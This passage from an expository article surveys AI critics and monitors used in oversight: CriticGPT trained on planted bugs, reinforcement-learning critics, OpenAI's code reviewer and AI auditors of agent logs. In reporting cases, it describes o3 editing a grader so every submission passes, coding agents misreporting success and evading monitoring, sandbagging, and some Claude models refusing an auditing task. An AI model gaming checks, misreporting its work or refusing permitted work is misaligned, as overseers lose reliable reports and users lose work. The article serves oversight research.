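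Some developers of mathematical models now check the stated reasons as well. Shao and colleagues used a second check, called meta-verification, to reduce the number of nonexistent flaws their proof checker reported. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) includes a prompt for generating training examples of the same kind of check. A model reads an evaluation of a proof and judges whether the alleged defects are real and whether the score matches them. The score requirement matters for unstated flaws because a low score needs a stated defect to support it. A checker could meet this requirement by stating the defect or by raising the score. The prompt also excludes from review every part of the proof that the evaluation treated as correct, so an evaluation that overlooks a flaw and gives full marks would pass.

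### Reasoning models that correct errors silently

Reasoning models can correct for a mistake in their final answer without pointing it out in the chain of thought they write first. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted arithmetic mistakes, such as 3 + 4 = 6, into the reasoning of four open models. On school mathematics problems, the three models from the DeepSeek-R1 family carried the mistake through to a wrong conclusion in their reasoning but then gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases. They openly corrected the mistake in fewer than 6% of cases, while the fourth model, Qwen3-4B, did so in 42.7%.

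The pattern persisted on newly written problems, and when the experimenters hid the question so that the model had only the corrupted reasoning to go on. This suggests that the models had not just memorised the answers, or ignored their reasoning and solved the problem again.

Phan and colleagues then compared the models' internal activity in these silent recoveries with that in ordinary correct runs. They called the average difference a critique vector. The words most closely associated with it included "Nope" and "Wait". Adding the vector to a model's internal activity while it looked for mistakes in other solutions raised the share of errors it located by about 5 percentage points on one benchmark, and subtracting it lowered the share. So the models had some error-finding ability that they did not use by default.

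The effect was much weaker for mistakes the models made themselves. On the same type of problem, when an R1 model's own reasoning reached a wrong conclusion, its final answer was right only about 7% to 11% of the time, according to the published figures. Inserted mistakes may be easier to detect because the model would not have written them. Experiments that use them could therefore overestimate how well a model detects its own mistakes.

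Models can also fail to detect a flaw or judge it correctly, and better explanations would not fix that. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) tested how well leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, grade real students' mathematics. None gave exactly the same mark as the experts more than 38% of the time. In the failures the study examined, the most common problem was misjudging how serious an error was, often by giving credit for reasoning the student had not shown.

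### Reading what a model leaves unsaid

Another approach is to look for the missing information inside the model. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* describes an early test with models trained to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Simple classifiers called probes, which read a model's internal activity, could usually recover the correct answer even when the model gave a wrong one. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal when models cheat to earn reward, and uses probes to detect it.

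Probes can raise D, but they still give only a verdict. A rater who learns that a probe has flagged a fifty-page proof does not know which step to check.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to turn a model's internal activity into text. One copy of the model learns to describe a pattern of activity in words, and another learns to reconstruct the pattern from the description alone. Closer reconstructions receive higher rewards, so the description has to carry information about the original pattern. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which the prompts had been translated into English but the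 responses had not.

The descriptions also contain false details. For a passage about a dynasty, for example, they might name a king the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat a claim as more credible when it recurs across neighbouring words, and they confirm important findings by other means. A rater would likewise have to check any flaw found this way against the answer.

The need for such tools is growing. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Neither finding is directly about critiques, but a model that can solve more without writing out its reasoning can also detect more flaws without writing them down.

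## Training critics with reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can take a critic beyond the imitation training used in 2022, because the critic tries out its own critiques and learns from their scores. But a rater who can't see what is wrong with an answer may not be able to score critiques of it accurately. When OpenAI trained CriticGPT in 2024, it dealt with this by planting bugs in code, so that raters knew in advance what a good critique should mention. Much of the work since then replaces the rater with an automatic test that rewards a critique if a model that reads it then produces a correct answer.

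### How CriticGPT learned from planted bugs

McAleese and colleagues took programming questions, along with ChatGPT's answers, from the data OpenAI uses to train ChatGPT. In their illustration of the method, a user wants a Python function that makes a list of n empty lists, and a contractor changes one line of the answer:

```
return [[] for _ in range(n)]    # ChatGPT's version
return [[]] * n                  # after the contractor's change
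```

Both versions look right when printed. The original creates n separate lists, but the changed line creates one list and refers to it n times, so an item added to one appears in all of them.

The training then went through these steps:

1. The contractor plants a bug like this one and describes it as if reporting it in a code review.
2. The contractor runs an existing critic on the changed code and checks that it misses the bug in at least one of three attempts. The team did not enforce this rule strictly, but found that it made the bugs noticeably subtler.
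3. The same contractor compares four critiques of the changed code, three by models and one made from the contractor's own description. The contractor scores each from 1 to 7 on several points, including whether it catches the planted bug, misses another serious problem, nitpicks or alleges a problem that doesn't exist, and then on overall quality.
4. A reward model learns to predict the overall rankings.
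5. The critic, a GPT-4 model, trains to write critiques that the reward model scores highly.

The published token counts imply about 7,300 answers with planted bugs and 5,700 unmodified ones, each with three or four model-written critiques. After training, searching through candidate critiques can make the critic more thorough but also lead to more false alarms.

### Why a known bug makes ranking more reliable

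A contractor who has planted a bug in an answer knows at least one flaw that a good critique must mention. When judging critiques of an ordinary answer, the contractor may favour one for its style, be unable to confirm an obscure claim, or fail to notice what a critique leaves out. Many ordinary answers also have no serious flaw, so the critic learns little from them about finding one.

The contractors' ratings support this. They agreed more often about whether a critique caught the planted bug than about whether it was comprehensive, included a nitpick or reported a problem that didn't exist. When they compared the overall quality of two critiques, they often disagreed if the code was an ordinary low-rated answer from ChatGPT. They agreed much more often if the code had a planted bug and they could read a description of it. This matters because a reward model can't learn much from a pair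 of critiques that two raters rank in opposite orders.

The team also trained critics using only critiques of unmodified code. These critics did much worse on both planted and natural bugs. McAleese and colleagues suspect that disagreement between raters produced a worse reward model. The smaller dataset may also have contributed, since leaving out the planted bugs removes about half of the critiques. GPT-4 scored this comparison, and the team did not repeat it with human raters.

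Knowing about one bug doesn't help a contractor judge the rest of the critique. In the "/safedir" example, CriticGPT correctly criticized the path check but also complained that the function opens files only for reading, which the request did not rule out. With no reference answer, a contractor has to decide whether such a comment points to a real problem, is a nitpick or is a false alarm. Contractors also tended to rate their own critiques higher than independent raters did.

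### Results on code

For comparison, contractors from the pool used to train ChatGPT reviewed code without help. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and look things up, and took a median of about fifty minutes per item. Other contractors then compared human and model critiques without knowing who had written which. They preferred the model's critiques more than 80% of the time on planted bugs, and CriticGPT's in 63% of comparisons on natural bugs, which ChatGPT had produced by itself.

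McAleese and colleagues think people did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews. Some contractors also didn't know the library the code used, and some planted bugs were simply hard to find.

The natural bugs came from answers that an earlier rater had marked down for a clear reason, so at least one person had already found each bug. The 63% figure is therefore weak evidence about mistakes that all raters miss. The planted bugs are a better test, because people reviewing the code often failed to find them.

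The team estimated, by rough extrapolation, that an ordinary ChatGPT model would need about 30 times more pre-training compute to miss as few planted bugs as CriticGPT did without the search. This estimate applies only to the kind of bug CriticGPT had trained on. On natural bugs, CriticGPT without the search could be less thorough than ChatGPT, partly because it had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. ChatGPT had also received more training. Compared with a version of ChatGPT that had a similar amount of training, CriticGPT was more thorough and more accurate on natural bugs.

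CriticGPT could also find bugs that a discriminator missed. The team trained discriminators to tell code with a planted bug from the original, then looked at the 10% of cases where the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong. Critics caught the planted bug in about 54% of them. In the 2022 summary experiment, by contrast, the model's verdicts had led to better choices than its critiques.

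### People and critic together

To test CriticGPT as an aid, OpenAI gave contractors reviews already filled in with its comments. The contractors kept or deleted comments more often than they edited them or added their own. The resulting reviews were more comprehensive than reviews people wrote alone. Compared with CriticGPT's own reviews, they had fewer false alarms and nitpicks but were no more comprehensive, so people contributed mainly by removing bad comments. They did not remove all of them, and *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (OpenAI, 2024) acknowledges that raters sometimes make mistakes after seeing a problem the critic has invented.

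On natural bugs, other contractors preferred reviews written jointly by a person and CriticGPT to unaided human reviews in 60% of comparisons. The rate was 63% for reviews by CriticGPT alone, so the person's corrections did not raise the overall preference.

Another experiment tested more directly whether critiques make ratings more accurate, and found no significant benefit. Contractors saw two solutions to a hard competition problem, only one of which passed its tests. They had 20 minutes to choose the right one and could not run the code. An early version of the critic, without the search, wrote one critique of each solution. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic had too little computation for the task, since it had only one attempt to find the bug, while ChatGPT had needed many attempts to solve problems this hard.

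The OpenAI team did not train a new assistant on ratings made with CriticGPT's help, because the experiment would have been expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better training data, but warned that a critic could introduce consistent biases. OpenAI announced at the time that it was starting to build similar critics into its rating process.

### A second look at "flawless" answers

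CriticGPT also found problems in data that OpenAI was already using. OpenAI ran it on a large set of ChatGPT training answers, most of them not code, that a first rater had called flawless. When CriticGPT alleged a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer judged the problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate check without critiques, a second rater gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

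The two percentages describe different sets of answers. The 24% group contains only answers that CriticGPT had flagged as having a problem, so they were probably worse to begin with. If CriticGPT flagged 25 of every 100 "flawless" answers, including all 6 that an unaided second rater would have marked down, that rater would find a problem in 24% of the flagged answers without reading any critiques. This is an extreme case, but it shows that selection alone could produce the difference. To measure the effect of the critiques themselves, researchers could use only flagged answers and randomly show or hide the critique.

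The result is still useful for deciding which answers to review again. Choosing answers whose critiques had high reward-model scores raised the chance of catching a problem and reduced false alarms. The result also suggests that a critic trained on code can find flaws in other kinds of work.

### Planting more realistic bugs

CriticGPT was trained on short pieces of code. Answers with planted bugs averaged about 400 tokens, and no task involved several files. The training also relied on bugs that a contractor could create with an edit and describe in a comment, rather than flaws spread across a program. On average, the planted bugs were more severe than natural ones and harder for people to find.

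McAleese and colleagues suggested training models to plant the bugs, which might make the bugs more like a model's own mistakes. *SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did this for mathematical reasoning. One model, the "sneaky generator", rewrites a correct step so that it contains an error, and the critic has to detect it. The winner gains a point and the loser loses one.

The generator could win by making a harmless change that only looks like an error. To prevent this, another model continues the solution several times from the original step and from the altered one. The altered step counts as an error only if the original leads to the right answer at least 75% of the time and the altered one never does. After two rounds of reinforcement learning, a small critic's score on ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in mathematical solutions, rose from 70.8% to 77.7%. But the game rewards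 the critic for its verdict on the step, so the critic can still earn the reward when its explanation is wrong.

Errors that a model makes on purpose may be unrealistic. In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) either told a coding agent to add a bug, or told it to add a feature without breaking anything and kept the cases where it broke existing tests by accident. Claude Sonnet 4 fixed 54.6% of the deliberate bugs but only 41.4% of the accidental ones. The changes that introduced the accidental bugs covered 4.2 files on average, compared with 1.3 for the deliberate bugs, though the 4.2 counts the whole new feature and not just the faulty part.

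Sonwane and colleagues found that training on accidental bugs gave results about 2% better with roughly half as much data. Their models learned to repair bugs, so it is not yet known whether critics would benefit too. Accidental bugs also come without a contractor's description of what is wrong, so the study had a model write a bug report from the failing tests. If a critic were trained on these bugs, its reward would depend on whether that report was right.

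### Rewarding critiques that lead to better answers

Planting bugs and ranking critiques takes a lot of human labour. A less laborious approach is to give the critique to a second model, have that model revise its answer, and check the result. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied this to programming with a method called CTRL. If the revised program passes all its tests, the critique earns a reward of 1, and otherwise it earns 0. The critic can't see the tests, and the model that revises the programs stays fixed throughout training.

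The critic first learns from examples written with the test results in view. It then writes several critiques of the same program, and training makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. In symbols, critique i has the advantage

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

where Rᵢ is its reward and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one critique out of four leads to a correct program, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The successful critique gets an advantage of 1.73 and the others get −0.58. If all four succeed or all four fail, the critic learns nothing from that program.

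On CodeContests, a set of difficult competition problems, the model Qwen2.5-Coder solved 7.88% on its first attempt and 11.76% after one round of revision with CTRL's critiques. In that round, it fixed incorrect programs for 4.73% of the problems and broke correct ones for 0.85%. When the critiques came from the same model without CTRL's training, it fixed 2.30% and broke 1.82%, so it solved 8.36% overall. After five rounds with CTRL, it solved 16.24%. CTRL's critiques also helped GPT-4o, a stronger model that the critic had not trained with, improve from 20.61% to 25.45% after five rounds.

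These critiques led to larger rewrites than the untrained model's critiques did. On another set of problems, 16.6% of the revised programs timed out, compared with 10.5% of the original programs. A large rewrite can earn full reward without showing where the original program went wrong.

### When revision is the only reward

Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, found that rewarding only the revision can produce a poor judge of whether an answer needs revising. They tried three rewards on school mathematics, where an answer key shows which answers are right:

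| First answer → revised answer | Reward for a correct revision | Reward for the change in correctness | Reward weighted towards repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right → right | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Right → wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Wrong → right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Critics rewarded for correct revisions, or for the change in correctness, became too cautious. They kept right answers right but fixed few wrong ones. Critics whose reward gave more weight to fixing wrong answers became too aggressive. They fixed more wrong answers but also made more right answers wrong. Each critic got better at recognising either right answers or wrong ones, and worse at recognising the other kind.

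A simplified calculation shows how the rewards could have this effect. Suppose the model always changes its answer when the critic alleges a flaw, and that the change always spoils a right answer but repairs a wrong one 30% of the time. If the critic thinks an answer has probability p of being wrong, alleging a flaw earns an average of 0.3p under the reward for a correct revision, while approving the answer earns 1 − p. The critic should then allege a flaw only when p is above 77%. The reward for the change in correctness gives the same threshold, since it only subtracts the score of the first answer, which the critic can't affect. Under the reward weighted towards repairs, approving earns only 0.2(1 − p), and the threshold falls to 40%.

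Xi and colleagues dealt with this by first rewarding the critic only for correct verdicts. In a second stage, they rewarded correct revisions while keeping a smaller reward for correct verdicts. On a standard set of mathematics problems, a small Qwen model got 45.7% right without a critic, 53.9% with a critic trained by CTRL's method and 58.4% with one trained by Xi and colleagues' method. The critics' verdicts were correct 71.4% of the time with CTRL's method and 85.2% with theirs.

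*RefCritic* (Tang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite problem in critics that learned by imitation. On problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, imitation raised the accuracy of one critic's verdicts from 51.8% to 80.6%, but when the model being critiqued revised its answers, its accuracy rose only from 14.4% to 15.0%. The critic often reached a correct verdict through flawed reasoning, and its suggestions were often vague.

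Tang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to reward correct verdicts. They later added a reward for successful revisions, which applied only when the critic had correctly rejected a wrong answer. The two models they tested improved by 6.8 and 7.2 percentage points over their first attempts. Most of this gain came before they added the revision reward, which was associated with a further 2.7 points for one model and 1.2 for the other. Teaching the critic to judge correctly can therefore provide much of the benefit, even when the aim is a better revision.

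### Why a critique that helps a model may not inform a person

Suppose a critique of the "/safedir" function consists only of an instruction to compare the two paths folder by folder. A capable model could use it to fix the problem with similar names, and the critique would earn full reward if the tests covered that problem. A rater would learn what to change, but not that the function lets users into "/safedir_old", and so would have no stated flaw to check. A critic could even write out the corrected answer for the model to copy. Tang and colleagues screened their initial training examples for critiques that gave away the answer. Conversely, a critique that correctly explains a flaw earns nothing if the model can't fix it.

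A revision can also succeed for reasons unrelated to the critique. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, tested this on writing tasks by giving the same model different feedback before it revised the same answers:

| Feedback before the revision | Gain in writing score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.97 |
| A generic critique | 1.01 |
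| The trained critic's critique of a different answer | 0.55 |
| The trained critic's critique of this answer | 2.78 |

About a third of the gain appeared without a critique. CTRL compares several critiques of the same answer, which cancels out the average benefit of a second attempt but can't show whether a particular revision succeeded because of its critique or by luck.

Kim and colleagues therefore had a judge model read the critique along with both versions of the answer. The judge rewarded the critic if the critique identified a real weakness, the writing model acted on it and that aspect of the answer improved. This produced larger gains than rewarding only the revision (2.11) or only the apparent quality of the critique (1.90). The best critic also depended on which model used it. When they trained the writing model on its successful revisions, its score rose by 3.63 points with a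 critic tailored to it, compared with 2.29 points with a critic tailored to a smaller model from another family. Critiques that suit one model better than another may suit a human reader less well than either model.

Models may even do better without the details that people need. *Feedback as an Interface* (Liu, Tomori and colleagues, 2026) gave models short or detailed versions of the same feedback on their translations. For one German sentence, the detailed version quoted the original phrase beside the mistranslation, so a person could check the complaint. The short version only gave the correct meaning and asked for a revision. Yet short feedback led to better translations in all 42 combinations of model and language pair, with an average score of 83.3 against 80.7. The original translations averaged about 83.5, so the short feedback mainly did less harm. No critic was trained on these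 scores, but one that was could learn to leave out the evidence people need to check its critiques.

In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a weak model could help a stronger one by giving it a general direction, such as to check a missing condition, without analysing the error. With this help, the stronger model's score on an instruction-following test rose from 61.6% to 72.1%. They noted that keeping every critique followed by a correct revision could preserve vague or irrelevant ones, so they also checked whether each critique was relevant and useful.

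All of these methods need a way to score the revised answer. Tests and answer keys provide one for programming and mathematics, but people often need critiques most on tasks that have neither. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* compares answers by preference, which still requires judging work that may be hard to judge.

Models sometimes accept false criticism, so their agreement is not a reliable sign that a critique is correct either. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tested 14 recent models as coding agents by falsely blaming their correct work for later failures. The agents could not check the accusation themselves and should have asked for evidence, but they damaged the correct work in up to 60% of runs.

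Some recent work again uses human responses as a training signal. *GoodPoint* (2026) trains models to give feedback on scientific papers, using the papers' authors' responses to reviews. Models without such training tended to write too much. GPT-5.2 averaged 20.7 separate points, compared with 5.7 for human reviewers. Readers complained that some of the models' points were vague or invented.

*EnGRICH* (2026) splits a model's critique into separate claims and compares them with critiques written by people. The splitting instructions keep vague praise and repeated claims, so the comparison includes any padding. But a reward based only on matching human critiques would have the same limits as training a critic to imitate them.

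## Missed flaws against false alarms

A critic that alleges more problems usually finds more of the real ones, but it is also wrong more often. Recall is the share of the real flaws that a critic finds, and precision is the share of its criticisms that are correct. Suppose a program has five real flaws and a critic has ten possible criticisms of it, ranked from most to least confident. With invented numbers, the developer could choose between lists like these:

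| Criticisms shown | Correct | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 100% | 40% |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 60% | 60% |
| 10 | 4 | 6 | 40% | 80% |

Recall can't fall as a critic lists more criticisms, because the longer list still contains everything in the shorter one. Precision tends to fall because the extra criticisms are the ones the critic is less sure of.

McAleese and colleagues found throughout their work on CriticGPT that critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, but also more likely to contain a nitpick or an invented problem. As an example, they compare a critique that correctly describes a serious bug but adds a false claim with one that makes two minor points and no mistakes. The first is arguably more useful, though less accurate.

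### Choosing how much a critic reports

After reinforcement learning, CriticGPT wrote short, fairly precise critiques. To get longer ones without filling them with false alarms, the team added a search called Force Sampling Beam Search. The search relies on the critiques' fixed format, in which CriticGPT quotes a passage of the answer and then comments on it.

1. The search adds the marker that opens a quotation, which forces the critic to pick a passage and comment on it. The critic does this four times, producing four critiques.
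2. The reward model scores the critiques, and the search keeps the best two.
3. The search removes the ending of each and adds the opening marker again. The critic writes four continuations of each, producing eight more critiques.
4. The search repeats the selection and continuation until it has completed four rounds, with 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 critiques in total.
5. From all 28, it picks the critique with the highest value of

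reward-model score + length modifier × number of quoted passages

The length modifier sets how much an extra criticism is worth. Here is how it could change the choice between three critiques, again with invented scores:

| Quoted passages | Reward-model score | Total with modifier 0 | Total with modifier 0.2 | Total with modifier 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
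| 5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 3.3 |

The search picks a critique with two passages when the modifier is 0, four when it is 0.2 and five when it is 0.6, even though the reward model gives the longest critique by far the lowest score. The modifier only counts passages, so only the reward model protects against padding.

McAleese and colleagues tried four settings of the search, which produced critiques with an average of two, three, four or five quoted passages, and used four passages as the default. Longer critiques were more comprehensive but contained more false alarms and nitpicks. Developers can therefore choose a balance between comprehensiveness and false alarms without retraining the critic. The search also made ordinary ChatGPT's critiques more comprehensive, but no setting made them as precise as CriticGPT's most careful ones.

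The team did not know which balance would produce the best training data, because testing this would have meant training a separate model on ratings from each setting. They also described the rate of false alarms and nitpicks as still quite high.

### OpenAI's code reviewer

CriticGPT reviewed one short piece of code at a time. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a later critic that OpenAI trained as part of its Codex coding models and put into everyday use. It reviews pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase.

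Most earlier automated reviewers were given only the changed lines, sometimes with a little of the surrounding code. OpenAI's reviewer can read the whole repository and run code. With these abilities, GPT-5 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms, and training specifically for code review improved the results further. Access to the whole repository lets a reviewer check whether another file already handles an error, which it might otherwise have to guess. Extra information can therefore improve both precision and recall.

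Instructions still move the reviewer along the trade-off. Developers can ask for only the most critical and certain problems, or for as many findings as possible. OpenAI accepted modestly lower recall in exchange for more reliable comments, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. Its rule for the value of a comment is

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

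Suppose that a real bug would cost 60 minutes if it got through, that checking the comment takes 5 minutes, and that a false alarm does another 10 minutes' worth of damage. If the comment has probability p of being right, its value in minutes is

60p − 5 − 10(1 − p) = 70p − 15

This is positive when p is above 15/70, or about 21%. With these costs, the reviewer should report some bugs that are probably not real. Other costs give very different answers:

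| Comment | Cost saved | Cost of checking | Cost of a false alarm | Worth showing if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bug | 60 min | 5 min | 10 min | 21% |
| Typo in a personal notebook | 2 min | 5 min | 10 min | never worth showing |
| Ordinary bug that is hard to confirm | 60 min | 60 min | 10 min | never worth showing |
| Serious security hole that is hard to confirm | 600 min | 60 min | 10 min | 11% |

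An hour is a realistic time for checking a comment. In a talk also titled *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz (2025) described dismissing comments on code Trębacz had written, then discovering only after an hour of close study that the reviewer was right. The very experienced engineers OpenAI had hired to evaluate the comments also found it hard to tell whether a comment was correct when they didn't maintain the code. This makes P(correct), which the rule depends on, difficult to estimate.

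### What happened in use

By October 2025, the reviewer was handling every pull request inside OpenAI and more than 100,000 external ones a day. Authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments, and more than 80% of the reactions to comments were positive. Neither figure measures precision. An author may ignore a correct comment because the problem is minor, or act on a wrong one. The 80% figure covers only comments that someone reacted to.

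Trębacz and colleagues also saw fewer cases in which accepted code later needed a bug fix. This measure is closer to a reviewer's purpose, but they give no figure, and other changes at the company could have contributed. Recall is even harder to measure in use, since nobody has a list of the bugs that everyone missed. If the reviewer makes no comment, the code may be sound, or the reviewer may have detected a possible bug with too little confidence to report it.

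The reviewer seems to work less well on code written by a model. It commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex, and 46% of those comments led to a change, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. The team also ran a controlled test on bugs in OpenAI's code that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed. The new reviewer found a consistently smaller share of the bugs in Codex-written code than in human-written code, and with less computation for thinking, that share fell faster for Codex-written code than for human-written code.

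Trębacz and colleagues suggest that model-written code may differ in how hard it is to verify. Another possible reason is that the same underlying model overlooks the same mistakes when writing code and reviewing it. The test can't distinguish these explanations. It also leaves out any bug that the earlier reviewer missed, so true recall could be lower on both kinds of code.

The reviewer found a large share of the known serious bugs even with a small fraction of the computation Codex had used to write the code. Additional thinking mainly reduced false alarms. This supports the assumption that checking code can take less computation than writing it, at least for bugs of a kind that a reviewer has caught before.

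### Why a checker used in training needs a different balance

When an automatic checker scores code during training, OpenAI wants it to catch as many mistakes as possible and accepts more false alarms. No developer has to read its criticisms, so checking them takes almost no time. A missed bug does more harm, because training rewards the model for writing it. If checking takes no time and a false alarm does as much harm as one lost minute, the threshold for an ordinary bug falls from 21% to below 2%.

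The training checker can also use extra information about the task, while the deployed reviewer often has to infer what the developer wanted. But false alarms that follow a pattern still do damage, because a model that learns to avoid them may write overly cautious or stylised code, which frustrates users. For this reason, OpenAI trains the deployed reviewer as a separate task.

When a critic assists human raters, its false alarms take up their time, as in everyday code review, and training can end up rewarding the flaws it misses.

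### When flaws are rare

Precision also depends on how many flaws there are to find. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested AI monitors on records of other models' work. The best caught around 80% to 90% of the bad cases at a false-positive rate of 5%, meaning that they wrongly flagged 5% of the clean ones. The table shows what a critic with 90% recall and the same false-positive rate would do with 10,000 outputs:

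| Share of outputs with a flaw | Flawed outputs flagged | Clean outputs flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 2% | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 500 | 2% |

The critic is equally good in every row. In general, if b is the share of outputs with a flaw, r is recall and f is the false-positive rate, then

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

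The 2% row is close to what *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found in 8,600 real sessions with AI coding agents. About 2% of the sessions contained a severe case of an agent misrepresenting its success, and about 2% contained a severe case of an agent evading monitoring. In one session, an agent reported converting a set of tests, although it had deleted one it failed to convert.

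At this rate, better recall raises precision only slightly. If the critic caught all 200 flawed outputs instead of 180, the share of flags that are correct would rise only from 27% to 29%. If it instead still caught 180 but wrongly flagged 1% of clean outputs rather than 5%, the share would rise to 65%.

Tests with planted flaws can therefore make a critic look more precise than it will be in use. If half the answers in a test contain a flaw, as in the top row, 95% of the flags are right, but that figure doesn't carry over to work in which flaws are rare. Clean examples matter in training too. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, found that AI auditors learned to invent alarming findings under some rewards, and that training had to include targets with nothing to find to keep false positives low.

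### AI auditors that read agents' logs

The same trade-off arises when models read the logs of AI agents, which record the agents' actions and sometimes their written reasoning. These logs can be far too long for people to read. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes METR's investigation of a hack by a swarm of agents, which left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis. It warned that the analysing agents were often unreliable, and that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the reviewed agent's perspective without question.

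Hall and Thompson measured the reliability of such auditors on the logs from METR's 2025 tests, which human reviewers had labelled for misbehaviour. They retested GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano and added three newer models: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 refused the task under METR's original prompt, which the study kept almost unchanged for comparison.

At a false-positive rate of 5%, the strongest auditors caught nearly all cases of reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to get a better score. In one case, OpenAI's o3 had to build a system to solve a programming problem. It found that it shared a software library with the grader, and edited the scoring function so that every submission would pass. Every auditor flagged this log.

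The strongest auditors caught about 80% of cases of sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do. In most of these cases, the experimenters had told a model to sabotage its task and then edited the instructions out of its reasoning, so the results may not carry over to models that sandbag without being told to.

Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested are not a feasible way to catch nearly every case of misbehaviour, because false alarms increase as the auditor catches more real cases. They still consider these auditors extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is.

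False alarms do less harm to an estimate because it is possible to subtract them. If an auditor flags a share q of all logs, the share that really contain misbehaviour is

b = (q − f) / (r − f)

In the 2% row of the table, the critic flags 670 of 10,000 outputs, so q is 6.7%. With r at 90% and f at 5%, the formula gives (6.7 − 5) / (90 − 5), which is 2%. This estimate doesn't require anyone to work out which 180 of the flags are right. But when misbehaviour is rare, a small error in f can change the estimate a lot. If the true false-positive rate were 6%, the same 670 flags would imply that only 0.8% of the outputs were bad. An auditor's error rates may differ by that much between labelled benchmark logs and other logs, so people would still need to check a sample.

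### What makes a criticism useful

Precision and recall depend only on whether each criticism is right or wrong, but correct criticisms can also differ in how helpful they are. In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, Cen, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of false claims, omissions and missing corrections. A model wrote detailed captions for videos, trained experts critiqued them, and the model used the critiques to revise the captions. The team then trained an open model, Qwen3-VL, on the results.

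To see which qualities of a critique mattered, the researchers had other models damage the experts' critiques in one way at a time. They measured how well Qwen3-VL then wrote captions, picked the better of two captions and wrote critiques. The caption and critique scores measure overlap with the wording of expert-approved texts.

| Critiques used in training | Example | Caption score | Better caption picked | Critique score |
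|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | "the man is wearing black, not white" | 18.2 | 89.8% | 41.7 |
| Correction removed, complaint kept | "the man is not wearing white" | 13.4 | 67.2% | 32.9 |
| One point left out | no mention of the clothes | 12.5 | 56.6% | 28.7 |
| One false claim | "the man is wearing blue, not white" | 12.1 | 47.1% | 21.9 |

All three kinds of damage to the critiques lowered the model's performance, and false claims lowered it most. After training on critiques with false claims, the model picked the better caption slightly less often than the 50% expected by chance. Critiques that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote without access to the video led to a similar result, 44.5%.

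OpenAI prefers an over-sensitive checker in training, but for a different use. Its checker helps to score code, whereas Qwen3-VL learned to imitate the critiques in its training data, including any false claims in them.

The table also doesn't fully separate false claims from omissions. When a critique made only one point, the instructions for leaving out a point were to replace the whole critique with a statement that the caption was accurate. That statement is false, so some of the damage in the "left out" row comes from false claims. The experiment measured what a model learned from human critiques, not whether critiques helped a person judge an answer. A rater who only has to decide whether a caption is wrong may need the correction less than a model that has to rewrite the caption.

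Cen and colleagues estimate that 47% of the critiques of summaries in OpenAI's 2022 dataset pointed out a problem without explaining how to fix it. They attribute this to OpenAI's data collection process, which did not require contractors to use their critiques to correct the answers. In the captioning project, experts had to keep improving a critique until the revised caption was right.

A second person then checked each critique and caption. The trained model picked the better caption 89.8% of the time with this check and 73.1% without it. Checkers received a bonus for correcting real mistakes and a penalty for wrong corrections, so they had a reason to look for errors but not to invent them.

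## How AI help changes human judgement

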